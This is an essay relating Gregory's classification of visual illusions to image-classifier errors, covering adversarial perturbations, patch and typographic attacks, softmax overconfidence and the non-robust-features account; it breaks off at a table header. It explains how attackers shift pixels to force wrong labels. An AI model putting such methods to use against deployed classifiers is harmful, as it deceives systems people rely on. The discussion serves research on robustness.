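# Adversarial Examples as Illusions: Testing Richard Gregory's Four Classes on Image Classifiers

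## Gregory's table of illusions and how image classifiers are fooled

A visual illusion is an error of seeing that people make in the same way every time. Richard Gregory (1923–2010), a British psychologist at the University of Bristol, spent much of his later life classifying illusions. He found four kinds by appearance: ambiguities, such as a wire cube that flips inside out; distortions, such as equal lines that look unequal; paradoxes, such as a drawing of a triangle that nobody could build; and fictions, such as a face that appears in the coals.

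An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. Like people, classifiers make systematic errors. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Engineers usually sort these errors by the method that produces them. Gregory sorted illusions by how they look to the observer and, separately, by their cause. Whether either part of his scheme applies to classifiers depends on what he put in his classes and on what a classifier's output can express.

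### What counts as an illusion

Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, defines illusions as "systematic visual and other sensed discrepancies from simple measurements", such as those made with rulers, clocks and photometers, which measure light. He chose this over the more obvious definition, a departure from reality, because physics describes the world so differently from how it looks that nearly every perception would count as an illusion. Under his definition, an observer has an illusion if two lines look unequal but a ruler shows that they match. A single careless misreading doesn't count because it isn't systematic.

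This definition doesn't depend on what the observer believes. Someone who has just measured the lines and can explain the effect still sees them as unequal. Gregory concluded that the knowledge people use to see is largely separate from the knowledge they use to think. He found this unsurprising, since perception must work within a fraction of a second to be useful, while a considered judgement may take years.

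Gregory based this definition on a theory of perception. He followed the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perceptions as unconscious inferences. The image in the eye does not determine an object's size, shape and distance, so the brain has to infer them using knowledge from the past. Gregory called the result a hypothesis about what is out there. He distinguished the signals that come from the eyes ("bottom-up") from two sorts of knowledge that the brain applies to them. One is knowledge of particular objects, such as that faces bulge outwards ("top-down"), and the other is general rules that apply to any scene, such as the rules of perspective ("sideways"). Either sort of knowledge may not suit a particular scene, and the observer then experiences an illusion even though the eyes and brain are working normally.

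### Four appearances and four causes

Gregory's 1997 table crosses the four appearance classes with four cause classes. The cause columns cover disturbances of light on its way to the retina (optics), disturbances in the nervous system's signals (signals), errors from general rules (rules), and errors from knowledge of particular objects (objects). Gregory grouped optics and signals under "physics" and rules and objects under "knowledge", and gave one example for each of the sixteen cells.

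| | Optics | Signals | Rules | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Mist | Retinal rivalry | Figure–ground | Hollow face |
| Distortion | Mirage | Café wall | Müller-Lyer | Size–weight |
| Paradox | Looking-glass | Rotating spiral | Penrose triangle | Magritte mirror |
| Fiction | Rainbow | After-images | Kanizsa triangle | Faces in the fire |

Gregory took the names of the four rows from errors of language. "People like us" is ambiguous, "he's miles taller than her" distorts by exaggeration, "she's a dark haired blonde" contradicts itself, and "they live in a mirror" is a fiction.

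The hollow face was the ambiguity that interested Gregory most. The inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face, bulging towards the observer. The pattern of light fits a hollow mask, but hollow faces are so rare that the observer's knowledge of faces produces the perception of a normal one. With both eyes open, the illusion lasts until the observer comes within about a metre, when depth signals from the two eyes override it and the face looks hollow. When the observer steps back, the face bulges again. Turning the mask upside down weakens the effect, as one would expect if familiarity with faces produces it. The same row of Gregory's table also includes mist, retinal rivalry and figure–ground ambiguity. Mist removes information and leaves the observer uncertain. In retinal rivalry, the two eyes receive images too different to fuse, and perception shifts between them in strange ways. Figure–ground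 ambiguity concerns which shapes in a picture are objects and which are the gaps between objects.

Distortions are errors of amount, such as length, size, curvature or weight. A mirage is an optical distortion, in which light bends and makes an object, or part of one, appear out of place. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length have a pair of fins at each end, and the line with fins that spread outwards looks longer than the one with fins that fold back over it.

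A paradox presents the observer with two things that cannot both be true. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three solid bars that meet at right angles and yet close into a triangle. A real object can produce the same image if its bars lie at different distances and their ends appear to touch from one critical viewpoint. Gregory's explanation is that the visual system follows the rule that features touching in the image lie at the same distance, which is false here. Other paradoxes have different causes. A person looking in a mirror sees a double behind the glass while knowing that the only person is in front of it. After long viewing of a rotating spiral, a stationary pattern seems to expand without getting any bigger, because the nerve channels for motion have adapted and those for position have not. In René Magritte's painting *La reproduction interdite*, a man faces a mirror that shows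 the back of his head, which contradicts what the viewer knows about mirrors.

Fictions are things people see that are not there. The Kanizsa triangle consists of a few dark shapes with pieces missing, arranged so that most people see a bright triangle lying on top of them, with edges that nobody drew. On Gregory's account, the brain postulates a nearer surface to explain the surprising gaps. After-images arise in the retina, from the local loss of visual pigment after intense or prolonged light. People see faces in the fire and galleons in the clouds because they apply their knowledge of faces and galleons on very little evidence. Gregory counted the rainbow as an illusion only for someone who takes it for an object, like a stone arch, that one could walk up to and touch.

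### Why the table needs both axes

Gregory himself singled out the distortions row of his table, which shows why an illusion's appearance should be kept separate from its cause. The Café wall, the Müller-Lyer figure and the size–weight illusion are all distortions, but he gave each a different cause.

The Café wall is a pattern of dark and light tiles in rows, with alternate rows shifted sideways and thin grey "mortar" lines between them. The mortar lines are parallel, but the rows look like long wedges. The pattern has no perspective or other depth cues. The effect depends on brightness, and it vanishes if the mortar is brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones. Gregory inferred that small asymmetries of contrast between half-tiles add up along each row, a process that occurs in neural signals.

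Gregory attributed the Müller-Lyer illusion to a misapplied rule. The brain normally enlarges what seems distant, to make up for its smaller image in the eye. Gregory held that the fins trigger this scaling even on a flat page, because the line with splayed fins matches the image of the far corner of a room and the line with folded fins matches that of the near corner of a building. His evidence was that the distortion disappears when people see the same figures in true depth, as real corners.

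In the size–weight illusion, a person lifts two objects of equal weight and the smaller one feels heavier. The error comes from knowledge of objects. Larger things usually weigh more, so the person prepares to lift the smaller object with less force, and it is heavier than expected.

A single cause can also produce all four classes of appearance. The rules column, for example, contains an ambiguity, a distortion, a paradox and a fiction. Appearance and cause do not determine each other, so Tyler (2022), in *The Nature of Illusions*, calls the scheme bivariate. But this is a fairly weak kind of independence, because the sixteen filled cells show that every combination occurs, not that all are equally common. Gregory put the Ponzo, Poggendorff, Orbison and Hering figures, with "many other illusions", into the same cell as the Müller-Lyer. An illusion's appearance class could still be a useful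 hint about its cause, though not proof.

### A tentative scheme, and its revisions

Gregory called the classification tentative and expected some of his attributions to be controversial. Placing an illusion in a column requires explaining it, and many illusions had no agreed explanation. He wanted "litmus test" criteria, experiments that would assign each illusion to its class, but admitted in 1997 that these hardly existed. The changes of mortar brightness and of pictorial depth come close to such tests. He also suggested using ambiguous figures, where perception changes but the stimulus does not, to separate errors of signal from errors of knowledge. He thought that selective losses of recognition after brain damage might reveal further classes.

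In *Classifying and explaining relationship*, an interview recorded in 2006, Gregory discussed the table's two axes, appearances and causes. He thought appearances were easy to sort because everyone can see them and "pretty well agree on the classes", while causes had to be determined by experiment. He distinguished a mechanism that fails from a sound mechanism that applies an unsuitable strategy, and compared them to hardware and software faults in a computer. In another interview from the same month, *Classifying illusions and representing the three-dimensional in art*, he explained that the table was meant to work together with theory. A theory can change the classes, and a gap in the classes can lead people to revisit the theory or look for a missing phenomenon, as happened with the periodic table in chemistry.

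Gregory continued to revise his table. *Ambiguity of 'ambiguity'* (Gregory, 2000) split the first class into two. Passive ambiguity is a failure to tell different things apart, as when a mixture of red and green light looks exactly like pure yellow light. In active ambiguity, one unchanging figure, such as the wire-frame drawing known as the Necker cube, gives rise to different perceptions in turn. In his last book, *Seeing Through Illusions* (2009), Gregory called the two kinds "confounded" and "flipping" ambiguity and added chapters on blindness, contrast and instability.

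The final version appeared after his death, in *Pictures as strange objects of perception* (2012). It keeps blindness, instability and the two ambiguities, and moves contrast back under distortion. Blindness includes both loss of sight and agnosia, in which a person, usually after brain damage, sees an object but fails to recognise it. Instability covers the striped patterns of Op Art that seem to shimmer and jump. The table also drops the optics column at one end and adds one for conceptual understanding at the other.

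Wenderoth (1992), in *Perceptual illusions*, found an earlier version of the table too dependent on theory. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, doubts that the word "illusion" has a coherent meaning. Tyler adds a fifth appearance class, "opposition", and his reprint of the table replaces three of the sixteen examples, with star twinkle in place of the mirage, the duck–rabbit drawing in place of the hollow face, and an effect of motion in place of figure–ground.

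### What a classifier computes

An image classifier receives a picture as numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model passes these through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings were adjusted during training, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each label. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used as a standard test, choose among 1,000 labels, so they produce that many raw scores.

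Raw scores can be of any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one. If the raw scores are z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose there are only three labels, and a picture scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "lorry". The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by that total gives 87, 12 and 2 per cent after rounding. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, here "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the answer would be the same without it.

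Softmax can make a classifier look confident even when none of its labels fits the picture. It uses only the differences between scores, so scores of −5, −7 and −9 give exactly the same percentages as 5, 3 and 1. Because the function is exponential, it turns a moderate lead into near certainty. With 1,000 labels, a label that scores 10 points above each of the others gets about 96 per cent. The percentages for the listed labels always add up to 100, whatever the picture shows. Training does little to correct this because, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, it teaches a classifier to separate its classes from one another but not necessarily from things that belong to no class.

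### The formal definition of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen, by search or design, to make a model err. The most studied kind is the small perturbation. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, f(x) for the label that the classifier gives, and d for a change to the pixel values. Then x + d is an adversarial example, in the form given by Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, when

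f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

In an adversarial example, the label is wrong and the size of the change, ‖d‖, is below a bound ε fixed in advance. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t must also achieve f(x + d) = t. In either case, the attacker usually adjusts d step by step in whatever direction most helps the attack, while keeping it within the bound.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes the two most common ways to measure the size of d: the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the largest change to any single pixel. On ImageNet, researchers often use the second with a bound of 4/255. Colour values in a digital image normally run from 0 to 255, so each value can change by at most four steps, which people seldom notice.

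The formula uses the bound in place of a human observer, on the assumption that a change this small leaves the picture looking the same and therefore leaves y correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a bound as "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity", and the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists alternatives that limit how visible the change is or require the image's content to be preserved. Like Gregory's definition, this one needs a standard from outside the observer. His came from a ruler or a clock, while a classifier's is a label, which for ordinary photographs is usually based on what people said they saw.

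Small perturbations are still an unsolved problem. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images with their correct labels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 30 ImageNet classifiers with this kind of defence from a public leaderboard. On average they labelled 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 47 per cent when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255. Reznik and colleagues tested four models, and the strongest one's accuracy fell from 79.7 to 62.3 per cent on a sample of 1,000 images.

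### A catalogue of failures

Small perturbations are one entry in a longer list. The main ways in which a classifier goes systematically wrong are these:

- A small perturbation alters the pixels slightly and changes the label, while people see the same picture.
- A patch is a small region of the picture in which the attacker may set the pixels to any values at all.
- A fooling image shows people no recognisable object, yet the model labels it with high confidence.
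- Corruption by noise, blur, fog or heavy compression brings down accuracy on pictures that people can still make out.
- An unusual pose, such as a bus lying on its side, can cost a familiar object its label.
- Where texture and shape conflict, as in the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, the label may follow the skin.
- Misleading writing in the scene can decide the label, so that an apple with a note reading "iPod" stuck to it comes out as an iPod.
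- Reliance on backgrounds shows when a classifier that has learned about cows from pictures of pasture misses a cow on a beach.
- A change of object can leave the label as it was, even though people now see a different thing.

Fog, odd poses and cows on beaches can appear in images without an attacker. Such images are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the model's training images. Small perturbations normally have to be found by deliberate search, as do most patches and fooling images. What counts as an attack also depends on the choice of bound. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) limits a patch's area but not how far the pixels inside it may change, so even an obvious patch can count as an attack.

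The formula does not cover the last entry in the list, in which the object changes but the model's label does not. The correct label is then no longer y, whereas a small perturbation changes the model's label without changing the object. A classifier could pass every test of stability under small changes and still fail in this way, possibly because it is too stable.

The catalogue mostly records how to produce each failure. It doesn't show whether two methods exploit the same weakness or whether their results resemble one another. Gregory meant the columns and rows of his table to answer those questions for human illusions.

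### What a single label cannot express

These failures are hard to sort by appearance because different kinds of image can produce the same output. Suppose a classifier gives a drawing of the duck–rabbit 50 per cent for "duck" and 50 per cent for "rabbit". It might give the same probabilities for a photograph of a duck beside a rabbit, or for a blurred photograph of one animal that could be either. Gregory would have put the drawing under flipping ambiguity and the blurred photograph under confounded ambiguity, but the photograph of two animals is no illusion at all. The final label, "duck" or "rabbit", does not even show that the probabilities were tied.

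A classifier cannot give some other reports simply because they are not among its labels. An ordinary list of object names has no entry for "these two lines are equal" or "nobody could build this", and it includes "nothing here" only if the designers added it. A classifier can therefore mislabel a Penrose triangle without making the same mistake that people do.

A multi-label classifier decides on each label separately, so it can report several objects or none. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) notes that a patch can make such a model miss objects that are present, report objects that are absent, or do both. In a classifier that must give exactly one label, these two errors always occur together, since every wrong answer omits the right object and supplies a wrong one.

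A vision-language model can express much more, because it takes an image together with text and answers in words. An experimenter can ask which line is longer, what else the drawing might be, or whether the object could exist, and the answer can contain a comparison, an alternative, a contradiction or a denial. *IllusionVQA* (2024) tests such models on optical illusions, some of them from the collection of the vision scientist Michael Bach. However, the Müller-Lyer figure is famous, so a model that answers "the lines are equal" may be repeating its training text regardless of what the picture shows. An experimenter can check by making one line actually longer and asking again.

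## Two readings of the four classes

If people and classifiers go wrong for the same general reason, Gregory's table of human errors should sort classifier errors too, and an error's class should be a clue to its cause. But the four classes may only describe how an error looks. A classifier's mistake could then resemble a human distortion or fiction and have nothing else in common with it.

### Illusions as out-of-distribution errors

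The case for a shared classification starts from how people and models acquire their rules. *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes human vision as a system that learned from the ordinary world. It reduces the raw signals from the eyes to objects and their relations, using assumptions that usually hold. An illusion is a picture that breaks one of these assumptions. The post concludes that illusions are the original, biological case of the errors neural networks make on out-of-distribution images.

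Gregory had argued much the same when he wrote that "atypical shapes give systematic errors". One of his examples was the Ames window, a flat trapezoid with the outline of a rectangular window seen at an angle. As it slowly turns, people who take it for a rectangle see its size and shape change bizarrely. Another example was grainy plastic that people mistake for wood. A classifier that labels a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin "elephant" seems to make a similar mistake. Gregory also thought that computer vision would need stored knowledge before it could compare with brains, and a trained classifier now has something like this knowledge in its parameters.

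This view may also be useful. Gregory defended his table by saying that "even a tentative classification may suggest where to look for answers", and may suggest new experiments. For example, one commenter under the LessWrong post proposes that an illusion is strong when the generalisation behind it has often proved true in the viewer's surroundings. The commenter attributes the Müller-Lyer illusion's variation between cultures to how many straight lines people grow up seeing. If so, a classifier trained on pictures with few straight edges should be less prone to the illusion, and this is far easier to test on a model than on a person.

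A commenter who found the idea appealing saw three difficulties with it. Attackers can push a classifier towards seemingly arbitrary wrong labels, whereas each illusion produces a specific, understandable error. Some adversarial examples are very hard to notice, while most illusions are easy to catch. And whenever engineers fix one class of adversarial examples, they find another that is slightly harder, while illusions seem fewer and more stable.

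The replies deal with the first two difficulties fairly well. Small changes that fool one particular brain may exist, but they would mostly fail on other people, and the illusions people know about are the noticeable ones. This has some merit, because an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a model's scores, which nobody can do for a brain. But the replies go too far in treating adversarial examples as mostly specific to one model, because perturbations made for one classifier often fool others.

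The answer to the third difficulty, that categories have fuzzy edges and so there will always be borderline cases, was weaker, because a panda image with a small perturbation is not a borderline case. The commenter accepted the first two answers and restated the third difficulty, that simple treatments such as adding noise and then removing it repair the average adversarial example but not the worst one.

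This argument also doesn't fully fit Gregory's table, because misapplied rules and knowledge fill only two of his four columns. After-images and mirages, for instance, require no wrong assumption about the scene. And if every error had the same cause, the four classes could not differ by cause. A supporter of the first view has to add that different kinds of wrong assumption produce errors that look different, so that a wrong rule about depth, for example, tends to produce distortions, and wrong knowledge about faces tends to produce fictions. The post offers no evidence for this empirical claim.

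### How benchmarks sort illusions

Some research groups have already used Gregory's classes, or similar ones, to build benchmarks (collections of pictures and questions) for comparing vision-language models.

*IllusionVQA* reviews both of Gregory's axes and classifies illusions by appearance. It treats every model as a black box, with no access to the model's internal settings or layer activity, so it could not classify them by causes inside the model.

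Its twelve categories fit the four appearance classes unevenly. Of the 435 questions, 134 are about impossible objects, which are paradoxes. Another 101 are about distortions, which include illusions of size, angle and colour and circles that look like spirals. Only 14 are about figures that switch between two readings, which Gregory would have called ambiguities. The other 186, which include questions about hidden objects and confusing photographs, have no clear place in the scheme.

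Of Gregory's four classes, the benchmark represents fictions least well. Its example is a realistic drawing of a cube on which a cup seems to rest, and it is disputed whether such drawings are illusions. The discarded pictures include a case of pareidolia, the tendency to see faces and other familiar things in random shapes, even though Gregory counts faces seen in a fire as fictions.

In *IllusionBench+*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also borrowed Gregory's four classes but placed them all under cognitive illusions, which drops the physical half of his table. Their description of the pictures also has "blur" where Gregory had ambiguity. The results do not separate the four classes, because all four are in one group of 164 classic pictures, alongside 597 photographs of misleading real scenes and some smaller groups.

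Other schemes sort errors by what people misperceive. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has categories for colour, motion, Gestalt effects (how people group parts into wholes), geometry and space, general illusions, and anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. The paper calls these out-of-distribution situations, in line with the premise of the first view, but most of its categories name the subject of an error rather than its form.

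Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, use a similar list of five. They put the Penrose triangle, a paradox in Gregory's terms, in a mixed group with the checker-shadow illusion, which he would class as a distortion. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of the same grey look different because one seems to lie in shadow. They treat models' sensitivity to changes in individual pixels separately, as an illusion with no human counterpart.

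Rogers objects to sorting illusions by subject because one mechanism, such as contrast or adaptation, can affect colour, size and motion alike. Scores in such categories are also hard to interpret. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered 88 per cent of the questions about motion illusions in Hou and colleagues' benchmark without receiving any pictures. It could apparently rely on the general knowledge that still pictures don't move.

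One benchmark does try to sort illusions by cause. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, divide 650 photographs by "underlying causes" into five categories: shape, colour and background, space, light and shadow, and association, where something resembles a familiar object. Three annotators reported what they saw, and the team kept only pictures that misled them in the way the uploader had described. The annotators then chose a cause for each picture, settling disagreements by majority vote. The categories are therefore causes of human error, judged by looking at the picture, and nobody checked whether they operate inside a model. They also overlap, since the definitions of shape and spatial illusions both mention occlusion, where one thing hides part of another.

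The models' scores give these categories only partial support. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Seed-2.0 and the largest Qwen3.5 model all did best on association. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did worst on shape, Seed-2.0 on light and shadow, and Qwen3.5 on colour and background. If the categories tracked causes of error that all models share, one would expect the same category to be hardest for more of them.

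Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, come closest to a scheme with two axes. They record separately where a misleading scene occurs, what people misperceive in it, and how the illusion arises. In one of their pictures, a mug full of milk looks upside down because the surface of the milk resembles the bottom of the mug. When asked to insert a straw, a model that misreads the picture plans to flip the mug over first.

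They found that accuracy differed by at most about 7 percentage points between kinds of place. On tasks that required a plan of action, it differed by up to 14 points between kinds of misperceived thing and by up to 32 points between mechanisms. This suggests that sorting by mechanism is more informative, although the five mechanisms had only 107 planning tasks between them. The mechanisms, such as unclear boundaries and unusual camera angles, still describe how a picture misleads a viewer, and a separate list describes how the models themselves fail.

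### The case that the classes name only appearances

Gregory himself supplied the main argument for the second view by attributing two distortions, the Café wall and the Müller-Lyer figure, to different causes. If similar errors can have different causes within one visual system, they could at least as easily have different causes in a person and a neural network.

Wenderoth also questioned the other axis, the causes. On his analysis, people use the word "illusion" for mismatches between perception and reality that arise from normal functioning and that nobody has yet explained. Their mechanisms are therefore unknown, so anyone who sorts them by cause has to rely on a theory, and any mistakes in the theory carry over to the classes. Wenderoth warned that classifying too early can hinder the search for an explanation, and that terms such as "top down" and "cognitive" may obscure matters. Rogers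 similarly complains that "cognitive" effects may simply be the ones that vision scientists do not yet understand.

This could happen with models. Suppose a vision-language model reports a dog in a picture that contains none. Calling this a fiction invites a comparison with seeing faces in a fire. The model may have applied its knowledge of dogs to very little evidence, as the comparison suggests, but it may also have learned that the usual answer to "Is there a dog?" is yes, and barely used the picture. A researcher who treated the name as an explanation would have no reason to find out which had happened.

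Gregory accepted that his classes depended on theory, and argued in a 2006 interview that the classification would be empty unless a theory supplied the criterion for each class. Tyler answers the rest of the objection by pointing out that explaining an illusion does not abolish it. If that is right, an illusion does not have to be unexplained, and the explained ones can be sorted by mechanism. Wenderoth's warning then applies most strongly where explanations are missing, as they still are for many model errors.

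### A machine version of Gregory's table

None of these schemes classifies a model's errors by both their appearance and their cause inside the model. The table below, an original adaptation of Gregory's, does. It is a proposal to test, and its entries are plausible candidates, not findings.

| | Camera and image damage (optics) | Network architecture (signals) | General learned biases (rules) | Knowledge of one category (objects) |
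|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Blur leaves "cat" and "dog" nearly tied | A small input size makes two different pictures identical | Outline favours one label and texture another | A hollow mask passes for an ordinary face |
| Distortion | A wide-angle lens makes a person at the edge seem too broad | Layers that compare neighbouring pixels misjudge a grey patch | Fins make one of two equal lines seem longer | A toy car seems as big as a real one |
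| Paradox | A reflection puts one person in two places | Separate decisions give both "indoors" and "outdoors" | A Penrose triangle gets three right angles | Magritte's mirror gets both a face and the back of a head |
| Fiction | Lens flare becomes a lamp | Blank margins added inside the network register as an edge | A Kanizsa figure gets a complete outline | An empty pasture gets a cow |

The rows describe the model's answer rather than how the picture looks to people, which is this table's biggest difference from the benchmarks. Many entries require a model that can give several labels or answer in words.

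The first column covers anything that alters the picture before the model receives it, such as fog, a poor lens or heavy compression. An error caused by such damage should disappear when the model receives a clean version of the same picture. The second column covers the fixed design of the network, including how much detail its input keeps and how its layers combine neighbouring pixels. An error caused by the design should remain when engineers train the same design on different pictures.

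The third column covers biases that training produces across many categories, such as a reliance on texture. Training on a different set of pictures should change these errors in many categories at once. The fourth column covers what the model learned about one category. Extra training pictures of cows away from pasture, and of pasture without cows, should correct the invented cow without changing mistakes about boats.

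Gregory could not have run most tests like these, because nobody can raise the same person again in a world without corners. Researchers can retrain a small network many times, but the tests in the last three columns require control over a model's design or its training pictures. If a company keeps its model closed, outsiders can usually fill in only the rows, along with whatever they learn from damaging and cleaning the pictures.

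The translation is weakest in the second column. Two of Gregory's signal illusions, the rotating spiral and after-images, depend on what the observer has just been looking at. An ordinary classifier processes each picture independently, so it has no equivalent of either. A network's design also affects which biases it learns in training. Changing either the design or the training pictures might therefore remove the same error, which would then belong in two columns.

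Small perturbations are missing from the table because their place is uncertain on both axes. If a slightly perturbed panda gets the label of another animal, the result could be called a fiction, since that animal is not there, or a distortion, since the change has pushed the scores away from their proper values. The cause could be architectural, if the network's layers amplify tiny changes, or a general learned bias, if training taught the model to use faint patterns that people ignore. Putting perturbations in one of these columns requires a theory of what causes them, and Wenderoth criticised this dependence on theory.

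### What each view predicts

The two views disagree about whether an error's appearance is evidence of its cause. Suppose researchers collect several hundred failures, assign each to a row by looking at the model's answer, and then assign it to a column with the tests above. Suppose too that general learned biases turn out to cause 40 per cent of all the failures but 80 per cent of the distortions. Learning that an error is a distortion would then double the probability of that cause. The first view predicts differences of this kind, so that

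P(cause | appearance) ≠ P(cause),

while the second predicts that the two probabilities will be about equal. Finding an example for each of the sixteen cells would not settle the matter.

The views also differ about remedies. If the first is right, a remedy that corrects one distortion should help more with other distortions than with ambiguities or fictions. If the second is right, a remedy should help with errors in the same column, whatever their class. Better training pictures of cows might then correct both an invented cow and a toy cow that the model takes for a full-sized one, although the first error is a fiction and the second a distortion. The pictures would not help with a misjudged grey patch if that error came from the design of the network.

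The first view implies that people and models should often make the same error on the same picture, at least where both learned their rules from similar scenes. The second implies that they should agree only where the causes happen to match. A person and a model might both be prone to fictions, for example, but different pictures might lead each to see things that aren't there.

Some agreement between people and models would favour neither view. The Ames room is misshapen, but through a peephole it sends the eye the same pattern of light as an ordinary rectangular room. Rogers points out that no visual system, biological or man-made, could tell the two apart from that light. A person and a model that both took the room for a rectangular one might work in entirely different ways, so a fair comparison needs pictures that contain enough information to determine the right answer.

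## The view that adversarial perturbations are not illusions

The machine version of Gregory's table left out small perturbations, the best-known way to fool a classifier, because nobody can assign them a row or a column without a theory of what causes them. But they may not belong in the table at all. A classifier that labels a slightly altered image of a panda "gibbon" may have responded correctly to evidence that people can't see. Or it may be wrong but not under an illusion, because classifiers don't experience how things look. The first argument depends on how perturbations work.

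### How tiny changes add up

The simplest account of why an invisible change can have a large effect comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They begin with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n.

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and the total shift is

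e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = e × m × n,

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values.

An invented model has 150,528 pixel values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and an average absolute weight of 0.01, so its absolute weights add up to about 1,505. If every pixel value changes by e = 4/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 23.6, although each pixel value contributes less than 0.0002 on average. With 1,000 labels, a lead of 10 points over every other label gives 96 per cent confidence, so a shift of 23.6 can overturn almost any ordinary lead.

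Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight in the invented model were exactly 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker raised or lowered each value by coin toss, the score would typically move by only about 0.06. In early experiments with handwritten digits, a designed distortion averaging 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise averaging 0.1 left it at 51 per cent, according to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*.

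Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something else. A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if the picture contains much stronger signals. One of their models, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of perturbed ones. The perturbation was the pattern of plus and minus signs in the model's weights, and to a person it looked like neither digit.

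Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. Their attack calculates how a small change to each pixel value would affect the network's error, then moves every value by e in whichever direction increases that error. They changed each value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Google's GoogLeNet classifier labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) uses this case to introduce the problem.

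*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of near-linearity. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were right, an image and its perturbed version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The account is therefore wrong about the shape of the network's response near an image. It may still be roughly right about the addition, because many small pushes can build up even if the weights change somewhat along the way.

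### Placing the panda

The panda could be a fiction or a distortion in Gregory's scheme. It could also be an ambiguity, because the picture now contains evidence for two animals, as the duck–rabbit drawing does. It cannot be a paradox, Gregory's fourth class, because a single label cannot contradict itself.

We can usually tell which of these classes a human illusion belongs to by what the observer sees. People looking at the Müller-Lyer figure see a line that is too long, not an extra line. But people looking at the perturbed panda see the same panda as before, so their experience doesn't help. The model's answer doesn't help either, because it would be "gibbon" in all three cases.

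The probabilities seem more informative, since an ambiguous picture ought to produce something close to a tie. However, the attacker controls how close the tie is. Suppose that the weights in the invented example are those for the difference between the gibbon and panda scores, that "panda" starts 11.8 points ahead, and that there are no other labels. The attacker can then choose the result by choosing e:

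| Change to each pixel value | Lead | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 for "panda" | "Panda", over 99.9 per cent |
| 1/255 | 5.9 for "panda" | "Panda", 99.7 per cent |
| 2/255 | None | A tie |
| 3/255 | 5.9 for "gibbon" | "Gibbon", 99.7 per cent |

The same attack on the same photograph produces a correct answer, then an apparent ambiguity, then an apparent fiction. All four pictures would look alike to most people. If the appearance class changes with a setting the attacker picks, we can learn very little about the error from that class.

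### The case that the model is not deceived

The best evidence that the model has responded to something real comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that ordinary photographs contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. For a task with two labels, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each image x. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero by some margin, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

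Training normally optimizes a classifier only for correct labels, so a faint texture that predicts "cat" is as useful as the ears or tail that people notice. If perturbations work by altering such textures, a perturbed picture should contain real evidence for its new label, and another network should be able to learn from it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a training set that looked completely mislabelled to a person, with cats marked "deer" and ships marked "dog". They chose a wrong label for each training picture and perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. They then trained a new network on the perturbed pictures with the wrong labels, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

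In one version of the experiment, they picked each wrong label at random. In the other, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that all the cats, for example, might be labelled "deer". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned the visible shapes would call every ordinary cat a deer. The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

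| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from reduced ImageNet |
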